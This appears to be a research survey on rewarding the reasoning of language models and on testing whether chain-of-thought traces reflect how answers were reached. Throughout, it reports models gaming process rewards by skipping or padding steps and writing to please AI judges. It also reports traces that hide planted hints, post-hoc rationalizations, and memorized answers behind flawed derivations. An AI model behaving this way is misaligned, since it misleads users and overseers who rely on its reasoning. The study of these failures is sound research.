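Miracle steps, in which a solution leaps to the answer, fell by 71%, while errors that don't affect the answer became more common. Mang and colleagues attribute this increase to longer solutions, which give the model more chances to make small mistakes. For most readers, a miscalculation in an unnecessary check is a smaller problem than a leap to the answer.

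These counts probably overstate the improvement. They leave out every solution that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score. Rubric training is meant to produce such scores, so this exclusion is likely to remove more flawed solutions from the rubric-trained model's count than from the other model's.

A more general concern is that Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the examples used to train the reward model, and judged the finished models. A model trained this way could learn to produce reasoning that Gemini rates highly but a mathematician would find less convincing.

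Gemini's false-alarm rate, measured against human labels, was almost the same for both models, which is somewhat reassuring. But the human labels show a smaller benefit from rubric training. In the labelled sample, the rubric-trained model had more sound solutions than the outcome-trained one (304 against 251) but about as many flawed ones (153 against 152).

The experiment can't separate the value of the rubrics from that of Gemini's knowledge. To do that, the team would have needed to train a third model on Gemini's direct judgments, without rubrics. They estimated that scoring every step this way would take about 200 calls to Gemini per problem instead of one, and decided it was too expensive.

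### A penalty that grows as the model improves

Ding and colleagues still checked answers against a key and changed only the reward for flawed positives, which are correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. Their method, FAPO, gives +1 for a correct answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a flawed positive and −1 for a wrong answer. A 4-billion-parameter judge model checks the reasoning behind correct answers for flaws.

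The reward of 0 has a different effect at different stages of training, because GRPO compares each solution with the average of its group. Let s be the share of sound solutions in the group and w the share of wrong answers. The mean reward is s − w, so the advantage of a flawed positive is

$$A_\text{flawed} = \frac{0-(s-w)}{\sigma} = \frac{w-s}{\sigma},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions and negative once sound solutions are more common. The table gives the advantages in four groups of eight solutions, calculated from the two reward rules.

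| Sound / flawed / wrong | Sound, outcome reward | Sound, FAPO | Flawed, outcome reward | Flawed, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 2 / 6 | – | – | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 2 / 1 / 5 | +1.29 | +1.60 | +1.29 | +0.44 |
| 5 / 2 / 1 | +0.38 | +0.71 | +0.38 | −0.71 |
| 5 / 3 / 0 | 0 | +0.77 | 0 | −1.29 |

The last row matters most for problems that a model has nearly mastered. When every answer is correct, an outcome reward has no effect, which could help explain why the flawed share stayed near 30% in the outcome-reward run that Ding and colleagues tracked. FAPO still favours the sound solutions. In the first row, however, the model has no sound solution to learn from, and FAPO reinforces lucky guesses exactly as strongly as an outcome reward does. It therefore does not directly help with problems that the model can solve only by guessing.

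Ding and colleagues deliberately spared flawed positives early in training. In a preliminary run, they had given these solutions the same −1 reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 eventually rose well above the outcome-trained model's, but it improved more slowly at first. They concluded that flawed solutions help a weak model find correct answers but hold back a stronger one.

With Qwen2.5-32B, FAPO improved accuracy on all six benchmarks in the comparison, including AIME 2024 (from 38.9% to 42.4%) and a programming test (from 28.6% to 33.6%). The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning also fell, as measured using Qwen3-32B.

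| Benchmark | Outcome reward | FAPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 45.7% | 42.0% |

The small improvement on multiple-choice science questions is unsurprising. The training problems were all mathematical, and a model can often choose the right option without a complete argument.

A harsher penalty for flawed positives might have worked better. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 32.1% with the outcome reward, 36.8% with the standard FAPO reward and 39.6% with a setting that starts discouraging flawed positives earlier, once sound solutions are half as common as wrong answers. The paper lists this setting as λ = −1/3, where λ is the size of the penalty, but its formula gives λ = 4/3. The −1/3 seems to be the reward for a flawed positive under this setting.

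FAPO has the same kind of circularity as the rubric experiment, because Qwen3-32B labelled the small judge's training examples and later measured the share of flawed reasoning. The accuracy gains don't have this problem, since they were measured against answer keys.

### Credit for single steps, and for whole proofs

FAPO still gives every token of a solution the same advantage. Xie and colleagues tried to reward each step separately. For each problem, GPT-5 compared correct and incorrect solutions and wrote a rubric of recommended steps, known pitfalls and optional extras. During training, another language model matched each rubric item to a step. The algorithm compared each step's score with the scores for the same step number in other solutions, and added the result to the ordinary advantage for a correct answer.

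Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose as follows:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| DAPO (outcome reward) | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Rubric score for the whole solution | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Rubric scores for each step | 72.5% | 75.8% |

Step scores clearly helped the models reach correct answers, but the evidence about their reasoning is much weaker. An AI judge checked one solution to each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and found no errors in the 14 solutions with correct answers from the model trained on step scores. After training on whole-solution scores, 2 of the 12 solutions with correct answers were flawed. However, a model that used flawed reasoning in 19% of its solutions with correct answers would still have a 5% chance of producing 14 sound ones in a row. The judge also found no flaws in the untrained model's four solutions with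 correct answers. The check did not include an outcome-trained model, so it cannot be used to judge whether step rewards improve on an outcome reward.

Outcome rewards aren't available for problems that ask for a proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to predict experts' grades for proofs, then used its scores to reward a model for writing better ones. The verifier had its own flawed-positive problem, since it could give a bad proof the right grade but justify the grade with an invented error. Rewarding the grade alone would reinforce this, so they trained another model to check whether the reported errors were real. The proof-writing model also had to grade its own proofs honestly. The resulting system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems, which shows that rewards for reasoning can support strong results. The researchers didn't train a copy on answers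 alone, so the result doesn't measure how much the reward for reasoning contributed.

### Process rewards that models exploit

Rewarding a model for good reasoning steps works only as well as the method used to judge them. DeepSeek-AI avoided such rewards when it trained R1 because it had seen models exploit them, and later experiments have shown several ways models do this.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a model directly on the combined step scores from a reward model. The scores rose during training, but answer accuracy stayed flat. The reward model was also less reliable on harder problems, where it gave low scores to many solutions with correct answers. Some of those solutions may have deserved low scores because their reasoning was flawed, so correct answers are an imperfect standard for judging a process reward.

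The way an algorithm combines the step scores can create a bad incentive. One common method multiplies them. If a reward model gives each step of a sound solution 0.9, a two-step solution earns 0.81 and a ten-step solution earns 0.35. The model being trained can raise its reward by leaving out steps, even if the individual scores are reasonable.

Ding and colleagues observed this behaviour with another formula, which rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error. The reward was meant to discourage unsupported jumps in the reasoning, but it produced more of them because the model learned to write only the steps it was very confident about and skip the uncertain ones. Accuracy improved at first, then stalled.

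Other rewards encourage a model to write too much. Xie and colleagues found that training on whole-solution rubric scores raised the average number of self-correction phrases per solution from 0.9 to 25.4. They interpret this as a way of earning marks for visible effort. That is plausible, but they didn't count the phrases in an outcome-trained model, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces grew longer without any rubric. Under a broader definition of repetitive looping that included duplicate paragraphs and repeated headings, the untrained model looped in 56.8% of its solutions, the rubric-trained model in 48.1%, and the model trained on step scores in 26.5%.

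When the team removed the comparison of each step across solutions from the step-score method, the model began putting its whole solution into a single step, and average accuracy fell to 56.8%.

AI judges can also reward a style of writing. Kim and colleagues trained a chess model with GPT-4o mini as the judge of its reasoning. The model's reasoning came to read like informal thinking out loud, which the judge may have scored as careful work. Two other AI judges gave its traces average scores of 2.2 and 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4 and 3.5 for the model whose claims a program had checked.

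Agrawal and colleagues propose to limit the damage by using step scores only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, and otherwise basing the reward on the answer key alone. When every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing from an outcome reward. This is common on hard problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model got every sampled answer wrong on 46% of problems in MATH and 83% in DAPO-Math. The researchers report average accuracy gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

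VeriGate switches off the step scores whenever at least one answer in a group is correct, so a faulty reward model cannot override the answer key. Because a flawed positive has a correct answer, any group that contains one gets no step scores. VeriGate can therefore reduce the share of flawed positives only indirectly, if training on problems where every answer was wrong teaches the model better steps.

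It may not prevent every form of exploitation on those problems either. A step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later ones, so a longer solution can earn more credit even if its steps score lower. If scores run from 0 to 1, the first step of a ten-step solution that scores 0.5 throughout gets 5, while the first step of a four-step solution that scores 0.9 throughout gets 3.6. The researchers prove that shifting or rescaling all the summed scores for a problem leaves the advantages unchanged, but this doesn't stop the method from favoring longer solutions.

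### The size of the effect according to human readers

Because AI judges shaped several of these rewards, human checks are the best evidence of whether process rewards reduce the share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. Three of the teams had people compare models trained with and without process rewards.

| Comparison | Answers rewarded | Steps rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, starting from five examples | 12.4% | 5.5% |
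| Uesato and colleagues, after imitation | 3.7% | 3.4–3.8% |
| Mang and colleagues | 38% | 33% |
| Ding and colleagues, three benchmarks combined | 25% (15 of 60) | 15% (9 of 60) |

The differences mostly favour process rewards, but they are modest. Those in the last two rows could easily be due to chance, and the one in the first row disappears if an error counts only when both annotators agree on it. The chess experiment found a much larger improvement, but in claims written in a format that the reward required. Process rewards seem to work best when a program can check exactly what the reward is meant to improve, which is rarely possible for ordinary mathematical arguments.

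The resources needed to check reasoning are a smaller obstacle than they were in 2022. Kim and colleagues computed the chess engine's evaluations in advance, so checking claims added only about 3% to the time for each training step. Their GPT-4o mini judge added about 25% to total training time, and FAPO's small judge added less than 20%. These figures exclude preparing rubrics, labelling examples and training the judges. Relying on a small judge also assumes that it can recognize flaws in the reasoning of the model it supervises, which becomes harder as the problems get harder.

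Most of the controlled comparisons used models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest, with 70 billion, dates from 2022. Greater size could increase or decrease the need for process rewards. In the chess experiment, the Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters lost nearly all their consistency under outcome training, while the one with 8 billion kept most of it, so larger models might need process rewards less. But R1-Distill-Llama-8B, about the same size as the largest Qwen model, lost two thirds of its consistency, so size alone doesn't predict how much damage an outcome reward does.

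## Tests of whether the written reasoning produced the answer

To test whether a model used its written reasoning to reach its answer, researchers change or remove the reasoning, have the model answer again, and see whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the model probably didn't need the written reasoning. Checking whether each step is correct can't show whether the model used those steps, even if the check is perfect.

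### Cutting the trace short

A common test is to truncate the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence and had the model answer from what remained. They treated later sentences as post-hoc if adding them no longer changed the answer.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes three tests from the same work. Researchers can add a mistake to one step and let the model continue from it, reword the start of the trace and let the model finish it, or replace the whole trace with dots. A model that relies on its trace should often carry the mistake through to a different answer, keep its original answer after the rewording, and fail to reach it when given only dots. No true record exists of how the model reached its answer, so researchers cannot check these results against one.

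How much a model needs its trace depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cut short the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B on two multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the models could often give their eventual answer almost from the start, before a second language model reading the trace could predict it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, early answers were near chance and improved as the trace grew. Probes that read the answer from the models' internal activity showed a similar contrast. Stopping a model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU but only 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

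### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues turned truncation into a score that they could track during training. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first k tokens of the trace, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. They measure the distance between the two with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(p)+H(q)\big),$$

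where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence runs from 0 for equal probabilities to 1 for opposite certainties. The causal importance of the trace is the average over all the places where it could be cut:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

In a made-up example with only four cutting points, suppose that two models write the same working for 17 × 24.

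| Part of the trace kept | Chance of answering 408, model that calculates | Chance of answering 408, model that recalls |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 2% | 90% |
| Half | 5% | 95% |
| Three quarters | 60% | 98% |
| All | 98% | 98% |
| **Causal importance** | **0.46** | **0.01** |

The other score, sufficiency, measures whether the trace contains enough information to reach the answer. Yu and colleagues first delete the final answer wherever it appears in the trace. A second model, GPT-4o mini, then follows the remaining steps to an answer, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A trace that contains 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and an instruction to add the results should score 1, because the second model can get 408 with or without the question. A trace that contains only an instruction to multiply the tens and units separately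 should score 0, because without the question the second model has no numbers to multiply.

Yu and colleagues call sufficiency a permissive measure because a trace can score 1 with steps missing. A trace can also score 1 with an invalid step. For example, a model told to cancel the 6s in 16/64 can get the correct answer, 1/4, whether or not it sees the question.

### Outcome training on 40 tasks

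In their main experiment, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises whose answers a program can check. For each task, they compared both scores before and after training.

| | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the score fell | 19 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Correlation between starting and final scores | 0.40 | 0.62 |
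| Correlation between change in score and gain in accuracy | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.57 |

Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so on those tasks the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote the trace. A companion run with Llama-3.2-3B on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, was an extreme case. By the end of training, the trace consisted of the prompt's placeholder text, "reasoning process here".

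Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. The threshold is approximate, since both scores also rose on the hardest problems in MATH, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. On those problems, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. One plausible explanation is that outcome rewards encourage a model to use its written reasoning when it can't learn the task any other way.

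Yu and colleagues tested this by training the model again with no trace. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model that answered directly did about as well, finishing 5 points ahead on average. On the other tasks, the model that wrote out its reasoning finished 18 points ahead. This comparison is the most convincing part of the study because it uses accuracy, which doesn't depend on how well the two scores work. It also makes the low scores less alarming. Many of the tasks with low scores are small manipulations, such as rotating a grid of numbers, that a model can evidently learn to do without writing anything down, so a useful trace gets no more outcome reward than an empty one.

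The result changed when the researchers had the model imitate good traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers, before outcome training. They did this for eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero.

| Traces imitated | Final causal importance | Final sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
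| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without imitation and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of traces. The model could therefore use a trace on these tasks, but outcome training alone hadn't led it to do so.

Adding either score to the outcome reward generally raised both scores, while final accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score just by copying the question into the trace, so the researchers removed paraphrases of the question and scored the traces again. The improvement remained. The added rewards didn't reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the model started near zero.

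### An objection to truncation

Truncating a trace disrupts its order and logic, but it also removes facts that the model might need. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group, argue in *CRoS* that truncation scores therefore mix up reliance on the reasoning with sensitivity to missing information. A model rewarded for being unable to answer early can also increase its reward by leaving useful information out of the early steps. They propose shuffling the lines of the trace instead, which keeps every line intact, and measuring how much less likely the original answer becomes.

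They trained Gemma-3-4B on two puzzles with different rewards and tested it on five others.

| Reward | Accuracy on the five unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.0% |
| Outcome only | 41.8% |
| Outcome and causal importance | 34.2% |
| Outcome and sufficiency | 43.8% |
| Outcome and shuffled steps | 46.8% |

The test had 500 problems, so shuffling's three-point lead over sufficiency could easily be chance. The drop to 34.2% under the causal-importance reward is less likely to be chance, and it suggests that this reward doesn't preserve accuracy on new tasks as it did on ReasoningGym.

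Shuffling would give a low score to sound solutions whose steps work in any order, such as a proof by separate cases. *CRoS* also calculates the score with a frozen copy of the untrained model, so the reward depends on how much that copy relies on the order of the steps. The trained model may rely on the order more or less than the copy does.

### Correct answers with no trace at all

Mang and colleagues removed all the written reasoning to investigate miracle steps, in which a solution jumps to the correct result without deriving it. They made their outcome-trained model give only a final answer and used a search procedure to collect its 64 most probable answers to each problem. The correct answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of problems on which the model had written miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems on which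 it had reached the correct answer through other flawed reasoning.

This fits the researchers' suspicion that the model had memorized many of these answers and jumped to them when its derivation failed. They considered several other explanations. Blind guessing can't account for the results, since 64 different random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would include the correct AIME answer only 6.4% of the time. But if a rough estimate narrows the answer to 100 plausible values, 64 different guesses from among them will include the correct one 64% of the time. For one AIME problem with the answer 540, the candidates included 600, 768, 900, 960, 1080 and 1200, which look more like estimates of the right size than a remembered answer.

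Mang and colleagues reply that such estimates should work much worse on OlympiadBench, where an answer can be a formula or a function, but the correct answer appeared about as often there. This is a reasonable argument for memorization, though some OlympiadBench answers are as simple as 2 or 2n − 2.

The researchers also doubt that the problems were easy enough to solve without written reasoning, because the model answers fewer than 20% of AIME and OlympiadBench problems correctly in one attempt even when it writes out its reasoning. That average covers all the problems, but the comparison between miracle steps and other flaws includes only those the model answered correctly, which are probably easier. The researchers call the link to memorization correlational.

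*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives causal evidence of memorization in a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The researchers studied a version that had improved on MATH-500 even though its training rewards were unrelated to good reasoning. When they copied internal activity from the trained model into the original, the original produced many of the newly correct answers. They could also raise or lower performance on problems the model had probably seen before by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in the middle layers. They found no comparable mechanism in a Llama model, and no clear sign of memorized answers on LiveMathBench, a benchmark they chose because it should not have leaked into the training data.

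Yan and colleagues also found signs that Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family as the one in the miracle-steps study, had memorized benchmark problems. This makes memorization a more plausible cause of miracle steps, but their experiments didn't examine miracle steps, and the training they studied used deliberately bad rewards.

### Guessing between a few options

A model can earn the reward on a multiple-choice question by guessing. If it can't solve a question with four options and picks at random, about a quarter of its samples get the full reward, and all of those correct answers come with flawed reasoning.

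Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, adjust the reward for this. They call a question solvable if the model's true success rate is higher than random guessing would give. If c of G sampled solutions are correct, and every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the true rate μ has a Beta(1 + c, 1 + G − c) distribution. With m options, the probability that the question is solvable is

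$$P(\text{solvable}) = P\!\left(\mu > \tfrac{1}{m}\right).$$

They multiply the advantage of each solution by this probability. They use a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a correct solution's ordinary advantage is just the share of wrong answers in its group. The formulas give these values for 32 samples and five options:

| Correct samples | Ordinary advantage | Probability of being solvable | Adjusted advantage |
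|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 32 | 0.97 | 0.6% | 0.01 |
| 6 of 32 | 0.81 | 50% | 0.41 |
| 12 of 32 | 0.63 | 99% | 0.62 |

Without the adjustment, training reinforces a correct answer most strongly when it is the only one among 32 samples, even though a model guessing at random would almost always get at least one right. When a question had few correct samples, an AI judge rarely found sound reasoning in any of them.

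Schumann and Riezler trained a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters on AQuA, a set of five-option algebra problems, and tested it on multiple-choice versions of two other sets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers whose reasoning was flawed, according to their AI judge.

| Training | AQuA | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 54% | 34% |
| Outcome reward | 36% | 54% | 29% |
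| Outcome reward with the adjustment | 35% | 50% | 27% |

The ordinary outcome reward substantially reduced the flawed share on AQuA but left it unchanged on MATH, even though accuracy on MATH rose from 45% to 63%. The adjustment brought a further improvement of one to four points, which was statistically significant overall. However, it also made the model's samples less varied and reduced its chance of getting at least one correct answer in four attempts.

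### Arguments that change with the wording

A model can also lean towards an answer because of how a question is phrased, and then write reasons for that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for this with 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" The correct answer is Yes for exactly one question in each pair.

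Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No 99% of the time when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. This is correct, and in the published example the model gave the sound reason that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat is in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model still answered No 63% of the time. In the published example of this answer, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. If comparing hemispheres had determined the first answer, the second should have been Yes. The valid argument for the first answer may therefore have played no part in producing it.

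The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general lean towards Yes or No on questions of that type. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 13.5% of pairs. Rates for reasoning models were much lower, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

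These inconsistencies don't prove that the answer came before the reasons. A change in wording might make a model recall different facts, such as a different release date for a film, and so reach a different answer. But in about 18% of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, the argument changed while the facts stayed consistent. Probing also showed that a model's internal activity partly encoded its lean toward one answer before it wrote any reasoning.

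Arcuschin and colleagues separately checked correct answers to 215 problems from the Putnam competition for university students, leaving out problems with easily guessed answers. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation

$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$$

has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, and correctly answered n = 1. In a new chat, the same model classified this step as obviously invalid.

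The researchers take such cases as evidence that the written steps misrepresent how the model reached its answer. These cases are weaker evidence than the reversed questions, because a model may rely on a bad step while solving a problem and still recognize it as bad when asked to check it. Models with extended reasoning took these shortcuts about 17 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same developers. The shortcuts also appeared in models trained without RLVR, as flawed positives had in Minerva.

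### Hints that the trace leaves out

In hint experiments, researchers know one of the causes of an answer because they planted it. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to MMLU and GPQA questions, such as a suggested answer from the user or an answer hidden in metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning trace mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in their experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it. Outcome-based reinforcement learning raised the acknowledgment rate modestly, but the rate then levelled off. When reinforcement learning instead taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

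Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. The scoring method also affects the measured rates. In an earlier study, Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

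Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace can omit a hint and still be part of how the model reached its answer. In their experiments on three small models, the usual test classed at least 80% of traces as unfaithful. But replacing those traces with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. A statistical analysis also showed that part of a hint's effect could pass through a trace that never mentioned it. For example, a hint might lead a model to emphasize facts that favour one option, and those facts might then lead it to the answer.

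They also found that when Gemma 3 4B wrote 16 traces for a question, there was a nearly 90% chance that at least one would mention a hint attributed to a professor. Sampling more traces made little difference for hints in metadata. They interpret the increase in mentions with more samples as a sign that traces are often incomplete rather than false, but someone who reads only one trace may still miss the hint.

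Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 newer open models with cues about a user's preferences, such as political views. They counted a trace as acknowledging the cue only if it stated an intention to tailor the answer. All 15 models did this less often when the cue arrived through a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The results show that a model that acknowledges cues in one setting won't necessarily do so in another, but they are weak evidence about mathematics because the questions had no single correct answer.

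### Silent calculations and influential mistakes

An answer that stays the same when the written reasoning is cut short may still come from sound reasoning that the model didn't write down. A model that multiplies 17 by 24 internally and then writes out 340 + 68 gets a low causal-importance score, even if its internal calculation followed the same steps. Low scores may therefore become weaker evidence of guessing as models get better at solving problems without visible steps. Lanham and colleagues similarly noted in 2023 that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful.

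It is also a mistake to assume that an influential trace is sound. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) uses a simple test that counts a trace as faithful if the model gives a different answer without it, and warns that such a trace can contain logical errors. Schumann and Riezler's results suggest that these errors are common in influential traces. They took several traces with the same correct answer and picked the one that scored highest on a truncation-based measure of faithfulness. An AI judge then checked whether that trace was sound.

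| Trace chosen | AQuA | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 81.5% sound | 63.3% sound | 90.2% sound |
| By highest faithfulness score | 71.0% sound | 56.0% sound | 87.0% sound |
| By greatest length | 53.0% sound | 36.0% sound | 61.5% sound |

These figures are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and a smaller model showed the same pattern. Choosing the trace that seemed to matter most to the answer gave a worse result than choosing at random. Length may partly explain this. A long, unfocused trace that reaches its answer late scores well on truncation tests, and the longest traces were the least likely to be sound.

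In one of Yu and colleagues' own examples, the model reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning. The example comes from their MATH experiment, in which average causal importance more than doubled, and they present it as a longer and clearer trace. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. This region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The trained model wrongly described it as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), then multiplied half the base of 6 by the height of 1.5 and also got 4.5. If the model really calculated its answer this way, the trace was causally important even though it was wrong.

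## What a rigorous-looking solution tells its reader

In the square region example, a reader could safely use the answer, and could perhaps learn from the trace how the model works, but shouldn't accept the argument. Readers need different evidence to trust the answer, to trust the trace as an argument, and to trust it as a record of the model's work.

| What the reader trusts | What has to be true | Evidence needed |
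|---|---|---|
| The answer | It is correct | An answer key, a direct check such as substituting it into the equation, or the model's accuracy on similar problems |
| The trace as an argument | Every step is valid and no needed step is missing | A line-by-line check by a competent reader or a proof-checking program |
| The trace as a record | The model reached its answer in the way the trace describes | Experiments that alter the trace or examine the model's internal activity |

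If a solution's argument is sound, its answer is correct, but a correct answer can also rest on a flawed argument. Even a sound argument can be a post-hoc rationalization, written to justify an answer the model reached some other way.

### How much a careful reading adds

Suppose that 30% of a model's correct answers come with flawed reasoning. A reader who has the answer key catches 60% of the flawed solutions and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 solutions with correct answers, the reader accepts 630 of the 700 sound ones and 120 of the 300 flawed ones. An accepted solution is therefore sound with probability 630/750, or 0.84, compared with 0.70 before anyone read it. A rejected solution is flawed with probability 180/250, or 0.72.

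In general, for a flawed share p and a reader with catch rate s and false-alarm rate f,

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{(1-p)(1-f)}{(1-p)(1-f)+p(1-s)}.$$

The table applies this to different shares of flawed solutions and different readers, with wrongful rejections fixed at 10%. Annotators found shares of 3.5% and 52% on the easiest and hardest problem sets in ProcessBench, and 90% was common among the models tested on IneqMath.

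| Flawed share of correct answers | Reader catches 30% of flaws | Reader catches 60% | Reader catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 97% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 30% | 75% | 84% | 95% |
| 52% | 54% | 68% | 89% |
| 90% | 13% | 20% | 50% |

Even a careless reader can trust an accepted solution to a grade-school problem, because nearly all the solutions were sound to begin with. But when an excellent reader accepts a solution to an inequality problem like those in IneqMath, it has an even chance of being sound. The lower rows probably overstate how much most readers can trust a solution they accept, since the same person usually catches fewer flaws in harder mathematics.

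### When the answer is unknown

These figures don't apply to a problem without an answer key, because the reader then also has to catch the solutions with wrong answers. In the next table, as before, 30% of correct answers come from flawed reasoning. The table assumes that the reader catches 60% of faulty solutions, whether or not the answer is right.

| Model's accuracy | Accepted solutions that are sound | Accepted solutions with a correct answer |
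|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 94% |
| 60% | 62% | 74% |
| 20% | 27% | 32% |

The same reader's approval means far less when the model is usually wrong. Solutions with wrong answers may be easier to catch, but even if the reader caught 90% of them, the 27% would rise only to 55%. Nobody knows how accurate a model is on unsolved problems, so a reader can't tell which row applies to them.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

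| What readers saw besides the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this less well than they suggest, since readers with the full trace accepted more correct answers and no more wrong ones than readers who saw only the answer. The trace seems to have helped a little, but readers still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The researchers prefer showing arguments for and against the answer, and readers who saw both accepted the fewest wrong answers. But with about 25 people per group judging eight answers each, the seven-point advantage over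 showing only the answer could be chance.

The readers were also poor at telling which explanation recorded how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding this in 83% of cases and the trace in only 57%, although a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the one-sided arguments after R1 gave its answers.

### What readers miss

A catch rate of 60% is close to what some real readers achieve. In an electrical engineering course that *VArsity* (2025) describes, 30 students looked for three errors in a solution by ChatGPT o1. Eleven students found all three and seven found none. Together they found 50 of a possible 90, or 56%, even though they knew they were looking for mistakes. One student who had first tried the problem alone got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT and didn't know what to do next.

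People catch some kinds of flaw much more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one piece of AI reasoning about whether the conduct in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. The team had altered most of the pieces, each in one of three ways, and asked participants whether the reasoning they saw contained a factual or logical error.

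| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% |
| A needed step removed | 39.4% |
| A contradiction added | 69.0% |
| An invented detail added | 66.3% |

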